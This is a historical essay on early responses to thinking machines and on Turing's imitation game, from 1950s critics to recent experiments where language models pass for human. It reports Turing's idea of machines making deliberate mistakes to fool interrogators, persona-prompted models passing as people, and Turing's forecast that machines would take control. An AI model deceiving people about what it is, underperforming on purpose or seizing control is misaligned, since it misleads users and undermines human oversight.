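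The fear that computers would take people's jobs reached Broadway in 1955 with *Desk Set*. In the play, an engineer installs a computer in the research department of a broadcasting company, and the head of the department, Bunny Watson, believes it will replace her staff. Cartoonists also drew on this fear. In one cartoon, described in a Penn State article on the historian Charles Yood's research, a boss whose office has an electronic brain shouts at an employee, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!" Yood found that the makers of business machines used a public relations campaign and testimony to Congress to dispute the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs.

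Pamela McCorduck told the best-known story about IBM in *Machines Who Think* (1979). In her account, sales executives worried that programs which played games and proved theorems would frighten customers away, so they decided to present the computer as no more than a quick moron. Lovelace's remark that it does only what we order it to do became a slogan. If this account is right, many people learned the Lovelace objection from IBM's advertising.

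The story rests mainly on McCorduck's interviews from the 1970s, and some of IBM's actions at the time do not fit it. IBM showed Arthur Samuel's checkers program on television in February 1956. By one recollection, Watson predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did. Hao Wang wrote his theorem-proving programs in an IBM laboratory in 1958, and IBM's own journal published Samuel's paper in 1959. So if the company turned against such work, it did so around the end of the decade, too late to explain what people thought of Turing in 1950. The evidence that employers feared talk of job losses is much stronger than the evidence that IBM shut down research on thinking machines.

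In a radio talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing expected great opposition to thinking machines from intellectuals who, like clerks, were "afraid of being put out of a job". He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

### Souls

Turing had listed feelings of this kind in the 1948 report. One was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rival in intellectual power, which he thought was as common among intellectual people as among others. Another was a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. Turing considered these objections purely emotional and said they did not really need refuting, though building the machines would probably have some effect on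 them.

He took more trouble in 1950. His article begins its list of objections with the theological one. Thinking is a function of man's immortal soul, it runs, and God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted no part of this, but he replied in theological terms:

1. The line is in an odd place, since animals differ more from lifeless things than people differ from animals.
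2. Other religions might draw it elsewhere. His example was a supposed Muslim belief that women have no souls. Islam teaches no such thing, and Turing was repeating a common European mistake.
3. The objection limits the power of God. Even an almighty God cannot make one equal to two, but He could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain.
4. The same goes for a machine. People who build one would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do. They would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

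Turing then called all this mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him, whatever they supported. In Galileo's time people had quoted the Book of Joshua, where the sun stands still, against the idea that the earth moves. The verse impressed people only while they lacked the astronomy to judge it.

His reply works against someone who holds that God *could* not give a machine a soul, but not against a believer who says that God *has* not done so. That position is consistent, but the believer can show that a given machine lacks a soul only by appealing to revelation.

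Turing next discussed in the article an objection he called "heads in the sand": "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful ..." He thought that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most who think about the subject at all. He connected it with the popularity of the theological argument, since both express a wish to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation. He did not think it worth refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

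Geoffrey Jefferson's Lister Oration was mainly about feeling, but he also said in it that the idea of thinking like machines "erodes religious beliefs that have been mainstays of social conduct" (quoted by Gonçalves). He was worried about conduct and did not claim that the beliefs were true. That worry is a reason to dislike the idea of a thinking machine, or to keep quiet about it, but it is not evidence about what machines can do.

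### A Christian defence of artificial minds

Religious believers disagreed about thinking machines. On 17 November 1952 Donald MacKay, a Christian physicist who thought that mental and physical descriptions complement each other, spoke in London to the Victoria Institute, a society for discussing science and Christian belief. He said he could see no "specifically Christian objection" to an artificial mind. He pointed out that God allows people to bring new personalities into the world by having children, and asked whether anything in Christian teaching limits what a body can be made of, "whether protoplasm or copper". He recommended a "reverent agnosticism", and thought it would harm the faith to deny a possibility that God seemed to have left open.

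He could say this because he did not identify the mind with the soul. He argued that the main division in the Bible is between spirit and the combination of mind and body, and that even human beings do not have spiritual life automatically but must receive it as a gift. A machine with a mind would therefore not threaten the doctrine.

MacKay also described how such a machine might learn to talk, as a kind of typewriter with 5,000 keys, one for each word. At first it would strike keys at random. Stored information would then change the odds, so that after "eaten my" it became more likely to print the name of a food. Supplying all the odds by hand would be an enormous labour, but MacKay suggested that the machine might work them out for itself from a large enough supply of English text. He thought a machine comparable to the brain would be impracticably complex, and was arguing only about the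 principle. He was right about the principle, since language models learn from text which words are likely to come next, though they use contexts far longer than two words.

Members of the audience disagreed with one another. Charles Coulson, a mathematician and theoretical chemist who was chairing, backed MacKay. He said that Christians who defend a "region of religion" inside the mind lose ground with each discovery, until religion is only "a sentimental nostalgia". O. R. Barclay objected that a machine with a random element shows only freedom from logical constraint, which is a small and negative part of free will. J. T. Aitken accepted that a machine might learn to make moral judgements of a sort, but held that it could not glorify God unless God gave it spirit.

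H. Martyn Cundy thought that what machines could do was irrelevant to Christian doctrine. He was concerned with an argument from C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* that if a man's reasoning is the product of mechanical causes, we have no grounds for trusting it, including the reasoning by which he concluded that he is a mechanism. MacKay answered that an algebra problem is not the product of the chalk it is written in, and that to show that a computer's answer follows from the data, one has to talk about mathematics, not electricity. This is a good answer, because if a calculating machine adds 25 and 100 correctly, a full account of its circuits gives nobody a reason to doubt the result.

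The evening shows that a believer could defend artificial minds in public and have an eminent scientist who shared his faith agree with him, but one evening with one society cannot show what British Christians thought.

### Dictators

In an interview of November 1946, Hartree said that the fashion of the past twenty years "to decry human reason" was a path leading straight to Nazism. Martin attributes the remark to Turing, citing an unidentified cutting dated 26 November. Gonçalves attributes it to Hartree, citing the *Daily Telegraph* of 7 November. Gonçalves is much more likely to be right, because the *Telegraph* is the earlier source, and the remark fits Hartree's letter to *The Times* and contradicts what Turing said in the same interview. The newspaper Martin cites probably confused the two men.

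Hartree, speaking eighteen months after the war in Europe ended, presumably meant that people who believed machines could think for them would stop valuing thought, as the Nazis had when they preferred blood and instinct. But Turing admired reason and wanted machines to have it. In his study of the dispute, Gonçalves links each man's view of the computer to his view of post-war Britain.

Jefferson made a similar charge in 1949. He said that the idea of thinking like machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness", but he did not name the dogmas.

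At the end of his 1952 article, Wolfe Mays imagined the doctrines of cybernetics reaching "the lower grades of the Civil Service", who would then treat people as mechanical objects even more than before. Aristotle had regarded slaves as human tools, and Mays thought it a short step from that view to a benevolent dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Men would be "inefficient digital computers" and God "the Master Programmer". Mays also compared Turing's plan for teaching a child machine with the conditioning of infants in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

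Hartree, Jefferson and Mays all worried about how people would be treated. That worry doesn't bear on whether a machine could think, since a government can treat people as machines whether or not machines have minds. The worry might even extend to machines, since people would have to ask how they ought to treat a machine that had a mind.

Turing's political forecast was more alarming than theirs. In his "heretical theory" talk he said, sounding quite cheerful, that once machine thinking had started it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that we would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

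### Cybernetics in the Soviet Union

The Soviet press attacked thinking machines harder than anybody in Britain did, although in 1949 Soviet communism was the obvious example of a dogma that treated people as machines. In January 1950 the American magazine *Time* put Aiken's Mark III computer on its cover with the question "Can man build a superman?" In May the journalist Boris Agapov mocked the article in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a Moscow newspaper. He thought capitalists dreamed of machines because machines do not join trade unions. In 1952 the same paper called cybernetics a science of obscurantists. In 1953 a philosophical journal printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist", and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

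Some of these attacks rested on the orthodox Marxist argument that thought is a product of the brain and of social life and cannot be reduced to mechanics. "Materialist" and Mays held similar views on this, though each associated the machine view of man with the other's side. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), found little sign of a campaign planned at the top. Much of the rest was routine work by journalists who had to produce attacks on American ideas and borrowed from earlier ones, often without having read Wiener.

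Soviet engineers were meanwhile building computers for military work, and their first had been running in Kiev since about 1951. Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the closed library of a defence bureau and decided that the critics were wrong. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov defended cybernetics in the journal that had published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" They presented it as a general theory of information, computers and automatic control. A Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared in 1958 and one of Turing's article in 1960. In 1961 the Communist Party endorsed cybernetics in its programme.

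This is the clearest case in the period of politics deciding what people could say about thinking machines. Between 1953 and 1955 the leadership changed, and so did the officials' idea of what the subject was good for, but nobody discovered anything new about minds.

### Telepathy

It is hard to tell seventy years later what sounded absurd in 1950. For example, the last of the nine objections Turing considered was based on extra-sensory perception, and he thought it "quite a strong one". He wrote that these phenomena seem to deny all our usual scientific ideas and that we should like to discredit them, but "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming".

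Turing worried that telepathy could upset the imitation game. If the interrogator held up playing cards and asked for the suit of each, a man with telepathic powers might name 130 out of 400 correctly, while the machine could only guess and might get 104. Guessing gives 100 on average and reaches 130 only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the interrogator would know which was the man. Or the interrogator might have the power to move things by thought and might unconsciously influence the machine's random number generator, so that it guessed better than chance. Turing proposed to put the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

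Respectable people believed in telepathy when Turing discussed it in 1950 as an objection to thinking machines, though some readers have taken the passage for a joke. The psychologist J. B. Rhine had been reporting successful card-guessing at Duke University since the 1930s, and the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad had endorsed the experiments of Samuel Soal, a London mathematician. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had tampered with his records.

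Educated opinion in 1950 was a poor guide to whether telepathy or thinking machines had a future. That year Alan Turing wrote in Mind, the leading British philosophy journal, that the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and began his next section by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments for thinking machines.

### How widely did people dismiss the idea?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the public in 1950 about whether machines could think. Mays wanted to know how people used the word "think", but said he could not embark on a Gallup survey and would consult the dictionary instead. The earliest good survey dates from May 1963, when Robert S. Lee's researchers interviewed 3,000 Americans. Lee described the results in *Datamation*, a computer magazine, in December 1966. Few of those interviewed had ever seen a computer, but many were fascinated by computers and uneasy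 about their supposed power to think. According to Martin, surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 also found a significant number of people who agreed with statements such as that computers "can think like a human being thinks". These people believed in thinking machines too readily, as Hartree had feared.

It is too broad to say that the idea of thinking machines was "widely dismissed". Hartree, Jefferson and Polanyi dismissed it, and all three were professors and Fellows of the Royal Society in 1949, when Turing was a reader, the rank below. Most of the people who built computers also dismissed it in public. Garvy (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that Simon and Newell's claims angered colleagues in America in the late 1950s. But nobody kept the other side from being heard. The BBC broadcast Turing's views more than once, *Mind* printed his article, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* sold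 well. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the Paris meeting of 1951, as Carpenter notes, and for the Dartmouth project of 1956.

The critics gave editors a dispute to report, which may even have helped publicise thinking machines. *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, an analysis of two popular science magazines from the 1950s to the early 1970s, compares the subject with parapsychology, where controversy attracts attention. That fits the events of June 1949, when a sceptical lecture in London put Turing in *The Times* and brought reporters to the Newmans' door.

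The surviving record also comes from very few people. Most of the British documents come from men in Manchester, Cambridge and London, and archives had reason to keep their letters and lectures. During the war, the US Army alone trained about a hundred human computers, mostly women with degrees, to calculate the tables that ENIAC took over. They knew better than any professor how much thought the work needed, but the published debate contains nothing from them. Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, has asked other historians for studies based on ordinary newspapers and magazines from about 1940 to 1960. In his request, *daily conditions on the ground*, he says he wants to understand people outside computing, including academics who were curious, indifferent, or sceptical and paying no attention.

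## Turing's imitation game and how it was received, 1950 to 1960

At the start of his 1950 article, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, it would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

### The rules

The first version of the game is played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, a short women's style, and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add "I am the woman,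 don't listen to him!", but this does no good, because the man can say the same.

Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. The test compares two error rates. If interrogators are wrong in 30 games out of 100 against men, a machine that also causes about 30 mistakes in 100 has done as well as the men, even though interrogators usually identify it correctly.

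The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, who type their answers. Players may boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

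The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry") and finds a checkmate after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the mistake, but it was probably deliberate, since he wrote later in the article that a machine playing the game would get some sums wrong on purpose.

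Turing allowed only digital computers to play, partly because "machine" is hard to define. He remarked that engineers might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and that this would deserve the highest praise, but nobody would call it building a thinking machine. He chose not to work out a theory of the game, and assumed that a machine would do best by answering as a man naturally would.

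Turing raised the objection, which he called "a very strong one", that a machine might think but lose the game because it thought so differently from people. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing replied that nobody need be troubled by this objection if a machine did play well. Success would therefore be evidence that a machine thinks, even though failure would not show that it doesn't.

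### The forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits could be programmed to play the game very well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this 30 per cent, which many people have taken as the pass mark, comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman.

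Turing's 1948 report helps explain why he wanted average interrogators. He wrote there that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that someone who has found out the rules of its behaviour will see less intelligence in it. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves concludes that Turing expected experts to be biased against the machine. Using average interrogators also made the test easier for the machine, because people who know little about computers may be quicker to see a mind in one.

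In the same paragraph, Turing called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He called these beliefs conjectures and said that conjectures do no harm as long as nobody mistakes them for proved facts.

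### What the article was for

Robin Gandy, a logician who was Turing's friend and his only doctoral student, recalled in the 1990s that Turing had intended the article "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the possibility that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the article quickly and with enjoyment, and read passages aloud to Gandy "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

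Gandy was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, but he knew Turing well, and his account fits an article in which Turing jokes about strawberries. That does not mean Turing was joking about the test, and readers have disagreed ever since about whether he was. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the test "a joke, sort of", and thought Turing had meant it as one way to evaluate a machine, not as the way to decide whether the machine was intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a strong enough test of thinking and challenged anyone to improve it.

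Gonçalves takes Gandy's word "propaganda" as a clue and asks whom Turing was trying to persuade. He argues that the article is essentially a reply to Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. This is easy to accept for the list of objections, since Turing names Hartree and Jefferson, and the argument from informality closely matches what Polanyi had said at the Manchester seminar. Gonçalves also thinks the three critics shaped the game itself, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

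Turing's earlier test used chess. At the end of the 1948 report, he described an experiment with two rather poor chess players and a third man who works out a paper machine's moves by hand. One player sits in a separate room and plays against either the other player or the paper machine, and he may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried a less ideal form of this experiment. In the same report, he called learning languages the most impressive thing a machine might do, "since it is the most human of these activities", but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and moving about to be feasible.

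By 1950 Turing had changed from chess to conversation. According to Gonçalves, he did so because Polanyi dismissed chess as a game with specifiable rules, while Jefferson demanded speech and a sonnet. Turing's marked copy of Jefferson's lecture and his own dialogue about a sonnet are good evidence of Jefferson's influence. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is weaker, because his remark about chess comes from his 1958 book, and Gonçalves infers that he had said much the same to Turing in 1949. Turing had also been thinking about question and answer since at least 1946, when he told a reporter that people would one day put questions to a machine as easily as to a man. He did not give up chess, either. His 1950 article ends by suggesting that people could begin by teaching a machine something abstract like chess, or by giving it the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English.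 He did not know which was right and wanted people to try both.

### The man and the woman

Turing introduces the imitation game with a man pretending to be a woman. His biographer, Andrew Hodges, thought this part of the article a "red herring" and one of its few unclear passages. Others have taken it literally and concluded that the machine must also pass as a woman.

Copeland rejects both readings. He argues that the game between the man and the woman is relevant because it sets the score that the machine has to match. But Turing later wrote that a man would take the part of B, and in 1952 he said that the machine had to pretend to be a man. Copeland therefore thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman. Copeland also insists that Turing offered a serious criterion for thinking, not a definition. Someone who breathes without help is alive, but so is a person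 on a ventilator. Likewise, a machine that plays the game well may be thinking, but so may one that plays it badly.

Gonçalves thinks Turing changed the players deliberately. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* he counts four versions of the game: man against woman, machine against woman, machine against man, and machine against machine, as when a computer imitates a differential analyser. He compares this with the physicist Ernst Mach's account of thought experiments, which vary the conditions gradually. For example, a stone falls to the ground from any height, so one imagines it higher and larger until it is the moon. On this reading, Turing was not designing a practical experiment.

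Gonçalves's boldest suggestion is that Jefferson also inspired the man and the woman in Turing's game. B plays the part of the real tortoise in Jefferson's joke about the disappointing mate, and the game answers his remark about sex hormones. If a man can pass for a woman in typed conversation, hormones do not determine how people talk. Gonçalves adds that Turing, as a gay man, had reason to be sure of this. Turing placed the two players side by side only in the article he wrote soon after reading Jefferson, not in the tests he described in 1948, 1951 and 1952.

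This is ingenious, but neither of the passages that Turing marked in his copy of the lecture is about hormones, and his article does not mention them. Men had also pretended to be women in parlour games before, so the idea need not have come from the lecture. Copeland's explanation needs fewer assumptions, because it relies only on Turing's question of whether the interrogator would go wrong as often. The article also reads less like a pure thought experiment towards the end, where Turing says that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and "doing the experiment described".

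### On the radio

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) defended the view that "it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". The talk was the second in a series on automatic calculating machines, whose other speakers included Newman, Hartree, Wilkes and Williams. His mother wrote that he did not listen to the first broadcast but plucked up courage for the repeat on 3 July.

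The talk relied on universality, which Turing now applied to the brain by treating it as one more machine that a computer could imitate. He conceded that people could reasonably challenge his assumption that one could in principle calculate what a brain will do. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible even in theory. Turing also hoped nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, which he thought would have something like "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

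Turing was more doubtful in private. At about this time he was writing to Beatrice Worsley, a Canadian doctoral student at Cambridge who had spent some months at Manchester. She told him that she was trying to think of a property of the mind that the imitation game could not duplicate, and felt that any such property must lie "in the direction of spontaneity". Swinton (2024), in *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve*, observes that few mathematicians of the time engaged with the article even this much. In a letter of about June 1951, Turing told her that any attempt to draw a sharp line between machine and brain would fail. But he also wrote that a thinking machine might need more storage "than we shall ever have", or that people might have the storage and never find the program.

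The BBC brought the two sides together on 10 January 1952 to record a discussion between Turing, Newman and Jefferson, led by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station, broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. It is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence, and its script appears as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952).

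Braithwaite asked Turing for a definition of thinking. Turing did not want to give one, and said that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head. He said that some properties of the brain plainly do not matter, such as having the consistency of cold porridge. He then described a test, but called the machines that passed it "Grade A" to avoid begging the question of whether they could think.

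Turing had changed the rules since 1950. A jury, whose members should not be experts on machines, now questions one hidden player at a time. Each jury has to judge quite a number of times, and the player is sometimes a man. Otherwise, Turing explained, jurors might say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, and it may use tricks such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

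Newman said he would like to be there for the contest, but supposed it would be a long time before the machine stood any chance with no questions barred. "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing answered. This was much more cautious than the article's forecast of fifty years, though that covered only five minutes of questioning and a machine that lost most of its games.

Newman, who had no doubt that machines could do more than arithmetic, also conceded that solving chess problems was a long way from inventing a new mathematical concept. Braithwaite thought that what people notice depends on their appetites and desires, and wondered whether a learning machine would need something similar. Though a critic of mechanical minds, Jefferson called man essentially a chemical machine, affected by hunger, tiredness and sexual urges. He used this to argue that a machine of valves would lack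 what makes people think as they do. He ended by joking that two machines might one day discuss on air why human beings think that they think.

No one changed their mind. Turing told a friend a few weeks later that Jefferson "certainly was rather disappointing". By then the police were pursuing Turing for a relationship with another man, which was a crime. He wrote that he feared people might use this syllogism in future: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

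### Replies in print

Wolfe Mays, in the 1952 reply that cited the dictionary, treated the game as a new definition of "thinking" that left out everything that happens inside a thinker. He had a point, because Turing had set the ordinary question aside as meaningless and replaced it with another. If "thinks" meant only "does well in the game", we would learn nothing about thinking in the usual sense from a machine's success. But Turing had called the game a criterion, and examiners routinely use criteria without redefining anything. A school can test whether pupils can swim by having them cross a pool, without claiming that "swim" means crossing a pool.

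*Mind* published few replies. In 1951 it printed a playful two-page note by Leonard Pinsky, "Do Machines Think about Machines Thinking?" In 1953 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued there, in "The Mechanical Concept of Mind", that however well a machine performed, its behaviour would not show that it was conscious. This was close to Jefferson's position, but Scriven later changed his view. In an essay of 1960 he proposed teaching a robot the meaning of our words, including the words for feelings, and building it so that it could not lie. If it was then asked whether it had feelings and said yes, he thought, people ought to believe it.

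The proposal tries to explain how anyone could discover feelings in a machine, a question Mays had left open. But a robot's honesty helps only if the robot has first learned to use "pain" correctly about itself. People teach a child the word when the child falls over and cries. A robot that cries out when it falls could learn the same way and would then honestly say that it was in pain, but a sceptic would still ask whether its teachers had attached the word to a feeling or only to a fall.

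Computer builders received Turing's test more warmly than most philosophers did. Maurice Wilkes, who had led the EDSAC project, wrote in a 1953 article in an American engineering journal, "Can Machines Think?", that if a machine ever passed the test, people would hail it as "one of the crowning achievements of technical progress, and rightly so". Oettinger's learning programs had run on EDSAC, so Wilkes knew how far off that was.

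Claude Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950, the month the article came out, and cited it in a survey of computers in the same issue of the journal. He also reread Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and take over, and found it "disturbingly prophetic". A Catholic priest had used the same novel against Turing in a letter to *The Times* in June 1949.

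### A machine that looks up its answers

In May 1953 Shannon and a young mathematician, John McCarthy, invited Turing to contribute to a book called *Automata Studies*. He declined because he had been working for two years on how living things get their shape. He said he expected to return to cybernetics "very shortly", but he died a year later.

In the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), Shannon and McCarthy discussed what they called Turing's definition of thinking. They liked the fact that it relied on behaviour and needed no ideas about consciousness. But they objected that a machine could, in principle, pass the test by looking up each reply in a "dictionary" of stored responses to everything that anybody might say, taking into account the conversation so far. Nobody would ordinarily say that such a machine was thinking.

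The dictionary would need roughly 2^600 entries, or 4 × 10^180, to cover every sensible thing the interrogator might type in five minutes. This assumes that the interrogator types about 600 characters, or 100 words, and uses Shannon's 1951 estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. By comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

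Copeland argues that the objection therefore fails against what Turing claimed. The dictionary machine would refute a *definition* of thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, including a universe with room for the dictionary. Turing needed only the claim that whatever plays the game well in the real world is thinking. Copeland finds a hint of this reply in the 1952 broadcast. Newman remarked that the Manchester machine could easily be programmed to find the best move in chess by trying every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

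Turing's forecast also limited the machine's storage to 10^9 bits. That is room for only ten million replies of 20 characters each, so a machine that could keep up an unrestricted conversation would have to compose most of its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made famous the objection that a machine could pass the test by looking up stored replies. The objection does show that to judge from a conversation that a machine is thinking, one must also know from its size and speed that it is not looking up its answers. Turing's test is therefore not purely a test of behaviour, even on Copeland's defence of it.

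### Dartmouth

In August 1955, while *Automata Studies* was in preparation, McCarthy, Shannon, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer, asked for funding for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Their proposal begins from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. Polanyi had denied this, and Turing had not relied on it, because he hoped that a machine would learn most of what it needed without anyone describing it.

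The Dartmouth proposal is closer to Turing where it sets out the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call "intelligent if a human were so behaving". Like the imitation game, this leaves aside what goes on inside the machine, but it does not require the machine to pass for a person. A program that proves theorems well satisfies the Dartmouth wording, so researchers could work on one ability at a time. Gonçalves thinks that this was the test's real contribution to the early field, and that the field's founders never contemplated running the test.

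Turing's article reached a much wider audience in 1956, when James R. Newman reprinted it as "Can a Machine Think?" in *The World of Mathematics*, a popular four-volume anthology. In 1963 the American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that the test had flaws but was the best anyone had proposed.

### The forecast tested

No program met Turing's forecast by 2000. Programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, mostly relied on ready-made phrases and changes of subject, as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had done in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions.

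This changed with large language models. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had participants talk for five minutes with one hidden partner and then say whether it was human, much as in Turing's 1952 version of the game. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real people in 67 per cent.

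The 1950 version is harder because the interrogator can compare two players directly. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with students and people recruited online. The interrogator questioned a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was human. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some models received a "persona" prompt describing what sort of person to be and how to write. The last column puts the results in Turing's terms.

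| Machine | Chosen as the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast allowed the interrogator to be right 70 per cent of the time, and both of the stronger models met it even without a persona. With a persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real people. The 70 per cent figure calls for caution, though, because ELIZA, a 1966 program with no understanding, came within seven points of it.

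In a separate experiment with longer, 15-minute conversations, interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59.3 per cent of games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*.

The experiment did not use Turing's own criterion, the success rate of men imitating women. A rate of 50 per cent is probably a harder standard, because it would be surprising if men seemed like women as often as women do. Turing would have had little reason to object to the personas, although Gonçalves holds that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, since Turing wanted its human failings to come from learning. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he allowed it to make spelling errors on purpose.

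Other experiments point the same way, with some limits:

- *Who are you?* summarises a game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a machine. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a machine.
- *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a machine. In 36 games the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small.
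- Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder by having a program imitate one of themselves to his or her own friends and colleagues. The interrogators preferred the real person in 13 rounds out of 20, which is too few to distinguish from guessing.
- With voices, which Turing excluded, machines do much worse. In *Human or Machine?* (2026) listeners took the best English-speaking system for a person 37.8 per cent of the time, and real speakers 86.7 per cent of the time.

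Turing's 1950 forecast came true about 25 years late. In 1952 he estimated that success would take at least 100 years, which meant 2052 at the earliest. If five or fifteen minutes of free questioning counts as success, that estimate was about 25 years too long.

### Speaking of machines thinking

Turing's forecast about the use of words has come true in one sense, though again not by 2000. People now say that a program is "thinking" while they wait for its answer, and the companies that make such programs put the word on the screen. The narrator of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) already treated the question as settled, explaining that, by Turing's argument, a machine that passed the test would be thinking "by any sensible definition of the word".

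Anyone who seriously says that machines think still expects to be contradicted. Turing seems to have supposed that opinion would change when machines succeeded in the game, but it did not. Jones and Bergen concluded from the machines' success that the test may not be a good measure of intelligence, and Bergen said that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (August 2026) reported an article in *Science* that calls for researchers to stop judging AI by how well it imitates people.

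Gonçalves uses "the AI effect" for this habit of no longer calling a task "intelligent" once machines have learned to do it. Turing had described the habit in 1950, when he wrote that people find any method a machine could use "rather base". Another explanation is that interrogators learned something from the result. A machine that wins by imitating slang and small mistakes has shown skill at a particular kind of acting, and one can admire that skill without deciding what else the machine can do. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose program fooled some friends of the person it imitated, still put "understanding" in inverted commas when they write about language models.
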